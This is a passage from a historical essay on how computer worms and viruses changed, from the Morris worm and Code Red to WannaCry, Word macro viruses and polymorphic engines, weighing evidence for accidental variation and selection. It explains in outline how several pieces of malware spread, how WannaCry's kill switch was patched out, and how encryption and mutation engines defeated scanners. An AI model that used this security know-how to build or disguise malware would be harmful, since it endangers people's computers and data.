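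At the time, people worried about variants made deliberately. The MIT team kept its reconstructed source code private because someone could easily have modified it and released a more damaging strain. By 8 December Spafford knew of at least eleven decompiled versions and was sure there were many more. When reporters heard that some of this code was circulating, they mistook it for a second outbreak.

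### How many machines the Morris worm infected

The widely reported figure of 6,000 infected machines has a very weak basis. On the evening of 3 November, a Boston television crew interviewed James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, who helped run MIT's computer systems. They said that the internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 60,000 came from a talk that Mark Lottor had given the previous month. Eichin and Rochlis write that the 10% "was a pure guess". Some journalists explained that 6,000 was 10% of 60,000, while others reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

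The worm could run only on certain types of machine, so even an accurate count at MIT would have been a poor guide to infections elsewhere. Spafford reports that Ohio State had no infections because all the machines the worm could have found there were of other types. Paul Flaherty told a mailing list that the worm had reached most of Stanford's Unix machines, which seem to have numbered about 2,500. If so, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infected machines, over a fifth of the supposed total. Spafford later wrote only of "thousands of machines" in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, and this evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

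The number of infections matters more for evolution than the number of machines, because every infection, including a repeat infection of the same machine, was a new chance for a copying error. Nobody counted infections, but the total must have been larger than the number of machines, possibly many times larger. However, the outbreak lasted only days, so even a lucky variant would have had little time to spread.

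From Tomlinson's Creeper to the Morris worm, people designed the replicators to copy themselves, with the possible exception of the ARPANET messages. The trouble came from side effects or from limits that failed. The limits seem to have been fragile. A crash during start-up kept a Xerox worm from ever reaching its planned size, and Morris's one-in-seven rule undermined his own check.

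## Email and internet worms, and where their variants came from

Later worms had more chances to change than Morris's did. Some ran on far more machines, a few have kept spreading for years, and several exist in dozens or thousands of versions.

### Worms that arrived as readable scripts

Christma Exec spread in December 1987, almost a year before the Morris worm. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003), in *Merry christma*, describe it as a holiday greeting that clogged corporate and university mainframes. It was a program in REXX, a scripting language for IBM machines. A recipient who ran it saw a crude Christmas tree while the script sent itself to everyone in the recipient's contacts file. WordDisk's *Christmas Tree EXEC* attributes it to a student at the Clausthal University of Technology in Germany. Ducklin (2022), in *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm*, points out that it had no destructive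 payload. It did its harm by using up network capacity.

Melissa, a macro virus of March 1999, worked in much the same way through Microsoft's email program. It mailed itself to 50 people from the user's address book, and Chen and Robert report that it reached 100,000 machines in three days. Its author, David L. Smith, received 20 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002). Cluley writes in *Memories of the Melissa virus* that Smith gave the FBI the name and address of Jan de Wit, who released the Anna Kournikova worm in 2001. That worm came from a toolkit, a program that assembles working malware from options a person picks from menus and can produce hundreds of slightly different viruses.

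ILOVEYOU began to spread in May 2000. Estimates put its reach at tens of millions of machines, though nobody counted them. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila, but prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no suitable law. About twenty years later, he admitted writing the worm. The attachment was a script in plain text, so every victim also received the source code. Within days, other people had rewritten the message and sent the worm out again. One version posed as a receipt for a Mother's Day order, a disguise clearly chosen because the holiday was about a week away.

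According to *The Ecology of Malware*, by Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues, most variants of major worms are trivial edits, such as a new date for the payload or a new website to attack.

### How one changed value made Code Red spread

The second version of Code Red shows how much one small heritable change can do. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, found it identical to the first version except for the seed, or starting value, of its random-number generator. All copies of the first version worked through the same list of addresses, so a machine infected late spent its time on addresses that others had already tried, and it never caught up if all machines worked at similar speeds. Only the machines furthest along the list found new victims, so infections grew by a roughly constant number per hour. In the second version each copy had its own list, so every new machine added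 to the rate of growth, which peaked at over 2,000 infections a minute. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, put the cost of the epidemic and its later strains at more than $2.6 billion.

Inheritance and selection are well documented here. Copies passed on the new seed, and the version with it left far more copies. Undirected change is missing, since a programmer almost certainly made the repair. Nobody has identified the author of either version.

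Administrators noticed the second version within about a day. Butterfield (2001), in *"Code Red" worm*, reported that logs at three sites showed two different patterns of attack, which pointed to a second version with a working randomisation routine. Administrators would probably also have noticed an accidental variant whose behaviour changed as conspicuously, but they could have missed one that behaved like its parent.

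A third worm, CodeRedII, appeared in August 2001 and was named after a string in its code. It shared almost no code with the other two. Sorting malware into families by name, as Vlachos and colleagues did with the WildList, could easily misclassify an unrelated worm like this as a descendant.

### Updates, rivals and published source code

Slammer, in January 2003, was the fastest of the big worms. It infected at least 75,000 database servers, most of them within ten minutes, and its author is still unknown. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. In a program that small, an error that damaged almost any part would stop it from spreading.

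The email worms of 2004 existed in many more versions. The people who wrote Netsky and Bagle sometimes released new versions within days of each other, and Netsky removed Bagle and Mydoom from the machines it infected. At its peak, Mydoom made up about one email in twelve, by one filtering company's count. Sven Jaschan wrote Netsky, but the people who wrote Bagle and Mydoom remain unknown. All three worms are among the ten families with the most entries in the WildList data of Vlachos and colleagues. People also wrote worms that depended on other worms. Crandall and colleagues mention Doomjuice, which entered through a backdoor left by Mydoom, and Dabber, which exploited a programming mistake in the Sasser worm.

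Some worms could gain new abilities after their release. Hybris, an email worm of 2000, downloaded encrypted additions from an internet newsgroup. Conficker, which infected millions of Windows machines in over 190 countries from late 2008, looked for updates at web addresses it generated, and a later version generated 50,000 addresses a day. Its creators, who have not been publicly identified, wrote the updates. Conficker checked each update's digital signature before running it, so an update with an accidental error would have failed the check.

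Mirai spread in 2016 among cameras, routers and similar devices that still had their factory passwords, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000 of them. One of its three creators, all of whom later pleaded guilty, published the source code that September, and many modified versions followed. Accidental changes were unlikely to produce new variants, because an infected device only searched for victims and reported them to a server, which then installed a fresh copy. As with the running part of the Morris worm, damage to the program on one device would not have spread to others.

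### Accidental changes in machine code

According to Chess, machine-language viruses hardly ever change by accident in the field. He gave one exception, Frodo, which had a bug that occasionally corrupted a small part of the virus at random. The damage fell in the payload, which rarely ran and was meant to overwrite the hard disk's start-up record. A damaged copy spread as well as an intact one, but it froze the computer when it tried to run the payload.

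Frodo is evidence of undirected change. Chess's account implies that copies inherited the damage, but he does not follow a damaged copy through later generations or report anything about selection. There may have been very little selection, because a routine that seldom runs rarely affects how many copies a virus makes.

The corrupted CIH variant is stronger evidence because it kept replicating, so both the undirected change and its inheritance are documented. Selection is still only inferred. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention several verified cases in which random corruption produced undetected variants, but CIH is the only machine-code case they describe. They also describe Microsoft Word's copying errors.

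### Viruses that travelled inside worms

A different kind of accident joined two working programs. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) gives the example of the virus Virtob and the worm Rimecud. Virtob adds its code to program files and changes each file's starting point so that the virus runs before the original program. Rimecud, which spread through file-sharing services, USB drives and instant messages, is itself a program file, so Virtob can infect it on a machine that has both. When the worm next sends out that file, the virus goes with it.

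Iliopoulos and colleagues had already seen the virus Pinfi travel on worms in this way. They add that security products did not always recognise an infected worm, which helped both programs survive. Crandall and colleagues, drawing on a book by Péter Ször, write that worms often carried three or four viruses at once. Many viruses, including Chernobyl (also called CIH), became important only because email worms carried them. The pairings were mostly accidental, though the writer of the virus CTX deliberately had it travel with the worm Cholera.

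An accidental pairing of a worm and a virus counts as undirected change, since neither author chose it. It is heritable if the worm copies its own file from the disk, as many email worms did. Code Red existed only in memory, so it had no file for a virus to infect. The scanners' failures are some evidence of selection, but nobody seems to have compared how well a worm spread with and without the virus.

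These combinations come closer to a new ability than the damaged viruses do, because a worm could now carry a virus across a network that the virus could not cross by itself. But copies of the virus that infected ordinary programs on the new machine had no worm to carry them further. The pairing also happened in a single step and joined two parts that people had designed, so it is not an example of small changes building up into something new.

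Botezatu reports that Bitdefender found 40,000 of these combinations in a pool of 10 million files, or 0.4%. Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) applied this rate to an estimated 65 million malware samples worldwide and arrived at 260,000, which assumes that the company's pool was typical of all malware. The count is of files, so one common pairing could account for thousands of them. It also does not distinguish worms that a virus infected after they arrived from worms that brought the virus with them. Botezatu's examples of infected malware include Bifrose, a Trojan, which is a type of program that normally does not copy itself. The count shows that such accidents were common, but gives little indication of how many of the pairs went on to spread. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012), a news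 report, noted that the company had no evidence that the pairs did more damage than the two programs would separately.

Antivirus programs may also have produced variants. Botezatu imagines a scanner that removes a virus from a worm and leaves the worm working but slightly altered, so that it no longer matches the worm's signature. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe this as something that happens, and also mention worm copies that were altered during network transfers, with the same effect. They do not name a specimen of either kind.

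### WannaCry's broken survivors

WannaCry has the most extensive record of possible accidental change in a machine-code worm. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and broke into Windows machines with EternalBlue, an attack that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen, allegedly from the US National Security Agency, and leaked. It infected around 230,000 computers in a few hours, according to ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*. The US government has blamed North Korea and charged one of its programmers.

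The worm encrypted files and demanded payment. But each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and quit if it got an answer. Two researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered the address on the first day, which turned this check into a kill switch.

In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie examined the versions of WannaCry that were still spreading. Between October and December 2018, Sophos products blocked 5,140,172 attempts to infect customers' machines. The attempts involved 12,481 different files, but only 40 attempts used the original WannaCry. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, and all of them had some way around the kill switch. The archive that held the encryption program was corrupt in every file, so these copies could spread but could not encrypt anything.

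The figures are consistent with one another, but the number of files makes the worm look more varied than it was. Three files produced half of the detections, and 476 produced 98.8%. The other 12,005 averaged about five detections each. A detection is one blocked attempt, and an infected machine can make many, so five detections might all come from one machine. The 2,725 files are 22% of the total but account for 97.8% of the detections. The claim that the surviving worm is broken is therefore well supported for nearly everything that was spreading in volume, but less certain for the rare files.

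#### Were the changes made by hand?

People almost certainly disabled the kill switch by hand. Mackenzie found four methods. About half of the files had the web address removed or altered, often with its last two letters replaced by "ff". The others had code changes that made the worm ignore the result of the check or jump over it. All of these changes look like they were made with a hex editor, a tool for changing individual bytes in a finished program. Matt Suiche (msuiche, 2017) had reached the same conclusion about an early specimen in *WannaCry — New Variants Detected!* on 14 May 2017. The specimen's internal spacing matched the original exactly, and it still contained the code that the change had bypassed. Rebuilding the program from source would probably have disturbed both. A Bitdefender analyst told SecurityWeek that some versions also had new Bitcoin addresses for the ransom, apparently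 added by different criminals.

Someone who wanted ransom money, however, had no reason to damage the archive, which broke the encryption. In SearchSecurity's *Broken WannaCry variants continuing to spread*, Hutchins blames amateurs who corrupted the file while editing the kill switch. He may be right, but this cannot have happened separately for each edit. Mackenzie found that the three most common files contained the same corrupt archive and differed only in how someone had removed the kill switch, and separate mistakes would hardly have caused identical damage. The archive was probably already broken when people made at least some of these edits, since nobody needs to remove a kill switch twice. Even if a person's clumsiness caused the damage, it counts as undirected because nobody seems to have chosen it for its effect.

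Its inheritance is also well documented. Suiche analysed a specimen that nobody had yet seen in the wild, and a year and a half later an identical file caused 29% of Sophos's detections.

The thousands of rare files are harder to explain. The Sophos researchers told SearchSecurity that most of them probably differ only in how the archive is corrupted. One of the researchers, Andrew Brandt, suggested that incomplete transfers between machines might be the cause, but said "we haven't observed it in action". BlackBerry's *Threat Spotlight* (2017) had looked for a copying fault much earlier, when its researchers had 53 different worm files. They found that each transfer began with the worm's size, so the receiving machine wrote exactly the right number of bytes, and they saw no bug that would produce variants. They concluded that somebody had repackaged the worm to get past blocklists of known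 files.

Both explanations could be right. BlackBerry's files came from the first days of the outbreak and differed in a program inside the archive, which suggests deliberate repackaging. The later files had archives that were already useless, and it is difficult to see why anyone would edit them thousands of times. BlackBerry's analysis shows that the copying routine was sound, but not that every transfer arrived intact.

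WannaCry could tolerate such errors unusually well. By BlackBerry's figures, 3,514,368 of the worm's 3,723,264 bytes, about 94%, belonged to the part that installed the ransomware and had no role in spreading, so a random error would usually land there. In this respect WannaCry was quite unlike Slammer and closer to Chess's lump of clay than to his eggshell. But if a rare file resulted from one bad transfer to a machine that Sophos protected, it never had a chance to reproduce. Undirected change probably produced these files, but inheritance and selection among them are undocumented.

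#### Did the damage help?

Selection clearly favoured copies without the kill switch. The original had not died out. Hankins said the kill switch stopped about 60 million "detonations" in June 2019 alone. Those copies started, reached the web address and quit, so they left no offspring and hardly appeared in Sophos's data. This is differential reproduction on a large scale, but people had made the favoured change on purpose.

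The broken archive may also have helped, because owners whose files are intact have little reason to clean their machines. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* (2019) counted more than 4.3 million blocked attempts in August 2019. WannaCry also skips machines it has already infected, so a copy with a broken archive keeps out a working one.

To show that selection favoured the damage, though, we would need to compare the damaged worm with a version that had a working archive and no kill switch. None of Mackenzie's 2,725 files was like that. Such versions may have spread and then disappeared because victims noticed them. Alternatively, the first successful copy without a kill switch may have been broken by chance, and all the others may descend from it. Every copy would then carry the damage even if it had no effect on how well the worm spread. The evidence fits both explanations, but the second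 needs fewer assumptions.

An accident could in principle have disabled the kill switch too. The web address has 45 characters, and almost any error in it would have made the worm check an address that nobody had registered. The changes Mackenzie describes look too tidy to be accidental. But the worm is still spreading, and abuse.ch, which collects malware samples, has a copy that a decoy machine caught and an analyst's tool examined on 31 August 2026. Someone could still search the newer samples for a kill switch disabled by a random error.

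## Accidental variants of macro viruses

Macro viruses routinely changed by accident and kept spreading, while machine-code viruses did so rarely enough that researchers described the cases one at a time. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, called accidental corruption the main source of new macro viruses between 1997 and 1998.

Concept, the first macro virus in the wild, appeared in the summer of 1995. A security bulletin, *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), named only six such programs the following February. Muttik put the total at about 5,000 by September 1999.

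### How a macro virus copies itself

A macro is a series of commands for an application to carry out. Macros in Word 6 and Word 95 used a language called WordBasic. Each macro had a name, and some names had a special meaning. Word ran a macro named AutoOpen whenever someone opened the document that contained it, and it ran one named FileSaveAs in place of its own Save As command. Most Word viruses spread roughly like this:

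1. A user opens an infected document, and Word runs the AutoOpen macro in it.
2. AutoOpen copies the virus's macros into the global template, a file called NORMAL.DOT that Word loads every time it starts.
3. From then on, the macros in the template run whenever the user opens, saves or closes a document, depending on their names, and they copy the virus into that document.
4. The user gives the document to somebody else.

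As in Chess's made-up example, the copying command usually identified each macro by its name and did not check what was in it.

In *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev treated a macro virus as a set of macros rather than a single program. He counted a set as a virus if it could copy itself and its copies could do the same. Any different set that could do this was a different virus, even if it was only part of a known one. This definition makes it easy to see what changed, but it also means that small accidents produce many "new" viruses.

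### Why damaged copies still worked

Word interpreted WordBasic during execution, so damage to a line that never ran had no effect. The copying commands took up only about one line per macro, so a random error would probably miss them.

Word did not necessarily stop when it reached a damaged line. Many virus writers began their macros with "On Error Resume Next", which tells Word to skip a line that fails and continue with the next one it can run. They presumably wanted to keep error messages off the user's screen, but the instruction also let a corrupted virus keep running.

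Many viruses also contained several copies of the code that made them spread. An author who wanted a virus to spread through Save, Save As and New could have put the code in one macro and called it from the others. Bontchev thought most authors pasted the same code into each macro out of laziness. A virus built this way could lose a whole macro and keep spreading, though less often or in fewer situations.

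None of this helped every macro virus. Chess noted that corruption generally destroyed viruses that consisted of a single small macro.

### Corruption in NPAD

NPAD was also a single macro, but a fairly large one. Five of its eight subroutines served only the payload, a message from Bandung in Indonesia that scrolled across the bottom of the window every 23rd time the user opened a document (Virus Bulletin, 1996). Chess estimated that this rarely used code made up about half of the virus's 100 lines, so a random error had a roughly even chance of landing where it did not affect copying.

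NPAD's encryption probably did little to reduce its tolerance for errors. Word encrypted the macro by combining each byte with the same one-byte key, so an error in one stored byte affected only that byte when Word decrypted the macro. A stronger cipher might have spread a small error across many bytes.

Muttik found a source of the damage in Word 6's faulty routines for copying macros. Any read or write error during copying changed the new macro unpredictably. For example, if a user removed a floppy disk while Word was copying a virus from it, parts of the copy would be corrupt, and Word would give no warning.

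Dr. Solomon's *Introduction to Macro Viruses*, from about mid-1997, counted about 70 variants of NPAD and attributed all but the original to this fault. Muttik gave the same explanation for about 200 variants in October 1999. The two texts share so much wording that they count as one source, but Chess, who worked for a different company, also attributed virtually all of the variants he knew of to corruption.

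Someone could have damaged a few of these variants on purpose. Bontchev's *Possible Macro Virus Attacks and How to Prevent Them* lists corrupted macros among the ways to get a virus past programs that look for suspicious code. But it is hard to believe anyone would do this 200 times to the same virus, and Word had a known fault that would produce the same result. I think the evidence for undirected change here is about as good as it could be without anyone having seen the change happen.

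There is also good evidence that the changes were heritable, since Muttik wrote that many macro viruses could replicate even when seriously corrupted. But we can't tell from the count how far any variant spread, and neither Muttik nor Chess gives a family tree showing how the variants were related. Changes were accumulating if some of the 200 descended from others, but if each came directly from the original, NPAD changed often and never by more than one step.

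The claim that corruption was the main source of new macro viruses is less certain, because it depends on what counts as new. At the end of May 1997, Dr. Solomon's counted "many hundreds" of macro viruses, or more than 1,800 if viruses that differed by a single bit were counted separately. Virus Bulletin's *A Word in Your Ear*, written that summer after the number of Word macro viruses had passed 1,000, discussed the growth as the work of virus writers. NPAD's 200 variants are 4% of the 5,000 macro viruses that Muttik reported in 1999, so if corruption was the main source, many other families must have produced corrupted variants too.

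### Losing macros: Rapi and Dzt

Some viruses changed by losing whole macros. Researchers called this devolution when the virus's own code caused the loss. The best-known case is Rapi. Its original form, Rapi.A, put seven macros into a document and eleven into the global template, some of them spare copies to pass on. Because of a bug, the virus failed to copy some of its macros when it spread through the Save command. This produced a smaller virus, Rapi.A1, which almost immediately lost more macros and became Rapi.A2. The table lists the macros in the template that Word ran at start-up or in place of a menu command.

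| Variant | Active macros in the global template |
|---|---|
| Rapi.A | AutoExec, FileOpen, FileSave, FileSaveAs, ToolsCustomize, ToolsMacro |
| Rapi.A1 | AutoExec, FileOpen, FileSave, FileSaveAs |
| Rapi.A2 | AutoExec, FileSave |

Rapi.A2 put only three macros into each document and was stable, so its copies did not shrink any further.

Unlike the bug in the first version of Code Red, Rapi's bug created differences between copies, and the copies passed these on. The author's mistake, made before release, therefore produced heritable variation.

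Rapi.A2 was not necessarily better at spreading than the complete virus. As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of infections happen through the Save command and that each of these permanently shortens the virus. After ten generations, only about 3% of the copies would still be complete (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), even if the short and complete versions spread equally well.

Rapi also lost different macros from the ones we would expect selection to remove. AutoExec contained the payload and had no part in copying, so selection should have removed it first, but it survived both steps. FileSaveAs disappeared, although it gave the virus another opportunity to spread.

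Accidents could also combine to produce more variants. A single corruption of AutoExec in Rapi.A created three new viruses, because the damaged macro survived each round of devolution. But separate lines could also produce the same virus. Another strain, Rapi.C, devolved into Rapi.C1 and then into Rapi.A2, which researchers already knew.

Dzt could lose a macro through outside interference. In a document, Dzt.A consisted of AutoOpen and FileSaveAs, and in the template of FileSave and FileSaveAs. Dzt.B had only AutoOpen in documents and FileSave in the template, yet it spread perfectly well. Bontchev found that many antivirus programs would create Dzt.B themselves if they knew about Concept but not about Dzt:

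1. Concept infects the template and installs four macros, one of them named FileSaveAs.
2. Dzt.A infects the same template. It adds FileSave and overwrites Concept's FileSaveAs with its own.
3. The antivirus program finds a piece of Concept and deletes all four of Concept's macros by name, including the FileSaveAs that now belongs to Dzt.
4. Dzt's FileSave is left alone in the template, and this is Dzt.B.

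The makers of the antivirus program did not intend this result, so the change was undirected even though a designed tool made it. The same program would probably have reported the template as clean, since Concept was gone. But this gave Dzt.B no advantage over Dzt.A, because the program could not detect Dzt.A either.

Users could also create a variant by hand, by deleting a macro. Chess's example is the virus Johnny, which had a macro called vGojohnny that only carried a comment from the virus's author. A user who found the name suspicious and deleted that macro would have left a working virus, and any scanner that relied on vGojohnny would have had trouble recognizing it.

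### Picking up foreign macros: CAP and Cebu

Snatching, in which a virus picks up a foreign macro and carries it along, could add working code, whereas corruption and loss can only damage or remove what the virus already has.

The author of CAP, a 14-year-old boy in Venezuela, had tried to prevent this. CAP normally had ten macros on an English version of Word and fifteen on others. To work in any language, it did not copy its macros by name. Instead it marked each one with a percent sign in its description, a short text that Word stores with the macro, and copied every macro that had this mark. It also deleted all other macros from a document before infecting it. But Word behaved in a way that the author had not foreseen:

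1. CAP is in the template, and its AutoExec macro has a percent sign in the description.
2. Another virus, or an ordinary package of macros, installs its own AutoExec there, without a description.
3. Word replaces the contents of the macro but keeps the old description.
4. CAP finds the percent sign and copies the foreign macro into the next document as if it were its own.

CAP could tolerate a lot of this because one macro, also named CAP, did all the copying. Two of the other nine were empty, and the remaining seven did little more than call it. The virus worked as long as it had the CAP macro and any one of those seven. If an accident deleted one of the ten macros at random, the virus would survive nine times out of ten. Random damage to single bytes would be more dangerous, since the CAP macro contained most of the code. Even so, the virus was much less brittle than the machine code Ray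 had in mind.

Cebu was even less selective. It had four macros, and only AutoOpen could spread it. Its author apparently assumed that the virus's macros would be the only ones in any document, and wrote a three-line loop that copied everything. One of Bontchev's customers suspected a virus and installed ScanProt, a tool that Microsoft had released against Concept. ScanProt consisted of WordBasic macros, so Cebu copied them into the customer's documents along with itself.

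This is close to the "evolutionary function" that Iliopoulos and colleagues later proposed, but Cebu's author apparently wrote it as a shortcut, not to make the virus evolve.

Bontchev later received stranger samples of Cebu. Antivirus macros had replaced both AutoExec and AutoOpen, and the macro that marked a document as infected was missing, but the set of macros could still copy itself. This is puzzling because only AutoOpen had been able to spread the original virus. AutoClose also contained copying code, but a bug always made it fail. Either something had allowed AutoClose to work or one of the foreign macros was doing the copying, and Bontchev does not say which. If it was a foreign macro, an accident had replaced the virus's means of reproduction with a part from elsewhere, which would be a more important change than anything known from NPAD or Rapi. It still would not be a new ability,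 since the set did nothing that Cebu could not do before.

The researchers had practical reasons not to record such cases separately. Bontchev wrote that it would be "plain silly" to treat every possible set of CAP's macros as a different virus, so he revised his definition to cover all of them. For viruses like Cebu, he recommended identifying only the macros needed for copying and then deleting every macro in the document. He admitted that a snatched macro could change a virus's behaviour drastically, for example by making CAP delete files on certain dates, and that a scanner would still report the ordinary CAP. This was reasonable for people who had to protect users, but it meant that researchers chose not to count the accidental variants most likely to have gained something.

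### Hybrids

If the foreign macro came from another virus, the result was a hybrid, and antivirus researchers called the process "mating". According to Chess, some variants of the Showoff virus carried a macro that originally came from Rapi. Muttik reported many known viruses that combined a virus with a macro from ScanProt. Bontchev thought that a hybrid of two viruses usually behaved very differently from both parents, though he did not describe one in detail.

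Something similar had already happened with the two Macintosh strains whose offspring Spafford called usually "sterile". However, the National Computer Security Association's *Virus Report nVIR* (1990), which seems to be about the same strains, nVIR A and nVIR B, describes offspring that could replicate. If a user ran a program infected with B on a system infected with A, part of A replaced part of B in that program. The combined virus behaved like A. It could infect a clean system, and its descendants were identical to it. Further crosses between the offspring and their parents produced other combinations. If this report is right, accidental hybrids could copy themselves unchanged several years before macro viruses existed, though they did nothing their parents could not do.

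Macro viruses exchanged parts only if they infected the same machine and happened to use the same name for a macro. "Mating" is therefore a loose term for the exchange, since sexual reproduction combines corresponding genes from two parents in every generation. Macro names overlapped fairly often because Word automatically ran only macros with certain names, so a virus was quite likely to have an AutoOpen or a FileSaveAs. The shared names also made a foreign macro more likely to run in its new virus.

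### Word 97 translated some of the viruses

In January 1997 Microsoft released Office 97, in which Word used a different language, Visual Basic for Applications. Word 97 could not run the old macros, so when a user opened an older document, it automatically translated the macros, including any viruses.

At the last moment, Microsoft had added a block that made the converter refuse to translate any macro containing certain pieces of text from well-known viruses, including Concept, Wazzu and NPAD. But tens of thousands of test copies of Office 97 were already in circulation without it. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, an account from 1997, somebody with a test copy probably opened and saved a document infected with Wazzu.A, a virus that occasionally moved words around. Wazzu.A could then run in Word 97, and the block did not stop it because the block only worked during translation.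 The account also reports finding an infected document on Microsoft's own website in early February.

The translated virus could spread in Word 97, which the original Wazzu.A could not do. In that sense translation came closer than corruption to producing a new ability, and the user who caused it probably did not know that a virus was involved. However, the converter was designed to make old macros work in the new program. Microsoft's programmers had solved the difficult part, and the virus benefited as any other macro would.

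Translation was also rare. In *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, Bontchev reports that in July 1998 he knew of 2,143 viruses for the older versions of Word, but of translated versions of only 94 of them, or about 4.4%. He found that random corruption created new variants much more often. Some of the 94 were not accidents, because the original virus was encrypted and Word could not produce a working translation until a person removed the encryption. In June 1998, the WildList recorded only five translated viruses as reliably in the wild.

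Bontchev may have prompted someone to translate a few Excel viruses deliberately. He had translated three or four in his laboratory and added them to the list of viruses that his scanner could detect. He gave no samples to anyone, but the same translated viruses later turned up in a large collection from a site where people exchanged viruses. He concluded that the collector had seen the names on the list and made the ones he lacked. The presence of a translated virus in a collection is therefore weak evidence that it was translated by accident.

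### Did selection favour any of the variants?

Macro viruses clearly changed without anyone intending it and passed the changes on. The evidence that some accidental variants outcompeted others is much weaker.

Some variants of NPAD may be real examples of the virus Chess imagined, which survives better without its conspicuous message. About half of NPAD's code was for a scrolling message, so some of the 200 corrupted variants very probably stopped showing it. A silent variant should have gone unnoticed for longer. But the original message was only a line of text at the bottom of the window on every 23rd opening, and nobody seems to have compared how silent and normal variants spread.

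Antivirus programs may have given accidental variants a different advantage. Bontchev, like Chess, thought that a scanner should leave an unfamiliar variant in place and ask the user for a sample. This avoided accidents like the creation of Dzt.B. But while the scanner removed the original NPAD or Rapi virus immediately, a variant with an unfamiliar macro could stay in the document until the vendor released an update. The advantage may have been small, because the user would know about the infection.

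CAP is the best documented case of a virus benefiting from variation. It spread around the world within weeks, which Bontchev attributed partly to most antivirus products being unable to remove it properly for months. Its changing set of macros was a large part of the difficulty. Some of this variation was deliberate, to make CAP work in every language version of Word, and some came from snatching. The variation helps explain why CAP did well compared with other viruses, but it does not show that any particular accidental form of CAP did better than the rest.

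To find selection among the variants, we would need counts of each variant over time, and the usual records were not detailed enough. Virus Bulletin's table for September 1996 has two reports of NPAD out of 166. It lists variants of some boot viruses separately but gives only family names for the macro viruses. Bontchev complained that the WildList included the virus Plagiarist without specifying which of several variants, so a reviewer tested his scanner on the wrong one. The lack of documented selection is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. I expect there was at least a little, because there were hundreds of variants and scanners recognised some and missed others, as they missed the corrupted CIH.

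### Why it stopped there

Macro viruses underwent heritable accidents that Ray would not have expected of ordinary software, but these produced no major new ability, probably in part because of the kinds of change available. Corruption replaced working code with garbage, and devolution removed working code. Snatching and hybridization could add working code, but only as whole macros already written for another purpose. A foreign macro did nothing unless it had a name that made Word run it automatically or another macro called it. There were also few macros to pick up, since documents with legitimate macros were rare, according to Bontchev.

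Another reason is that the conditions did not last. Corruption became very rare in Office 97, and Muttik no longer considered it a source of new viruses. Viruses also had fewer separate parts to lose. The new language allowed several functions in one module, the unit that Word copied, so most authors put the whole virus into a single module. By October 1999, nobody had reported a virus written for Office 97 that lost a module and kept spreading.

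Viruses could still combine in Office 97, sometimes inside one module, but the combination could fail in more ways. Muttik described three outcomes. If both viruses had a function that ran when a user opened a document, the duplicate names caused an error and neither virus worked. If one ran when the user opened a document and the other when the user closed it, they could spread together. Otherwise, the mixture could behave in complicated ways and might later lose parts or stop replicating.

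The change of language also kept most of the variation that had accumulated in older viruses from carrying over to Word 97. Word 97 could not convert encrypted viruses, such as NPAD, into working ones. A corrupted variant might have escaped Microsoft's block by losing the text that the block looked for, but it would still have been encrypted. None of NPAD's 200 variants could therefore work in Word 97 unless a person decrypted it. Conversion would also have erased some differences between variants. Bontchev worked out that three variants of Wazzu would become the same virus, because they differed only in details, such as spacing, that scanners had to ignore in the new language.

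A later update to Office 97, called SR-1, blocked the usual route of infection. Macros could still copy modules from a document into the global template, but copying from the template to a document failed without any message. A translated virus could therefore infect one machine's template, but according to Bontchev, none could spread further. By the time he wrote, virus writers had already found ways around the block, such as copying directly from one document to another. As with Walker's game ANIMAL, there is no sign that an accidental change ever restored the copying, although here several people restored it on purpose.

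Accidental change did not stop completely. Gambler, a virus written for Word 97, gained one blank line in the middle of its code every time it replicated, and its copies inherited all the earlier lines. Bontchev could not explain why. The changes accumulated over many generations, but each was the same and had no effect on how the virus worked. A researcher could have counted the blank lines to estimate how many generations separated a specimen from the original.

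After Office 97, the most common source of new variants was users who edited viruses by hand. The new version of Word had an editor that made this easy, and Muttik wrote that the vast majority of the edited viruses could still spread, even when the user had been trying to disable them. These edits are hard to class as either designed or accidental. The user changed the code on purpose, but to stop the virus, so the change was hardly more directed towards spreading than a copying error. A clumsy edit could also hide a virus from a scanner, and it might be impossible to tell from the code alone whether this was deliberate.

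## Why self-disguising viruses varied without evolving

Copying accidents gave the macro virus NPAD about 200 variants. Some virus writers produced far more variety on purpose by building in a program that changed how each copy looked. These viruses could take billions of forms but evolved very little, and brittle code was not the main reason.

### How a polymorphic virus makes new forms

Virus writers turned to encryption to get past scanners that matched known bytes. Cascade, in 1988, kept its main part, or body, encrypted, and a short routine decrypted it when the infected program ran. Nachenberg illustrates this with a letter shift in which a key of 1 turns "VIRUS" into "WJSVT" and a key of 2 turns it into "XKTWU". A new key for each copy made each body look different. But the decryption routine had to stay unencrypted so that the computer could run it, and scanners searched for that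 routine instead.

A polymorphic virus closes this gap by writing a new decryption routine for each copy. Beaucamps (2007), in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*, dates the first family, Mark Washburn's Chameleon viruses, to 1990. The best known of them is 1260. In outline, such a virus copies itself as follows:

1. The decryption routine restores the body in memory.
2. The body contains an engine, which assembles a new decryption routine. It chooses among instructions that have the same effect and mixes in others that do nothing.
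3. The virus encrypts a copy of its body to match the new routine.
4. It attaches the routine and the encrypted body to another program.

In 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, or MtE, as a separate module. A programmer could make any virus polymorphic by linking it to this module, as Luo explains in *Developments and Defenses of Malicious Code*. Nachenberg wrote that some of the more complex engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of different routines.

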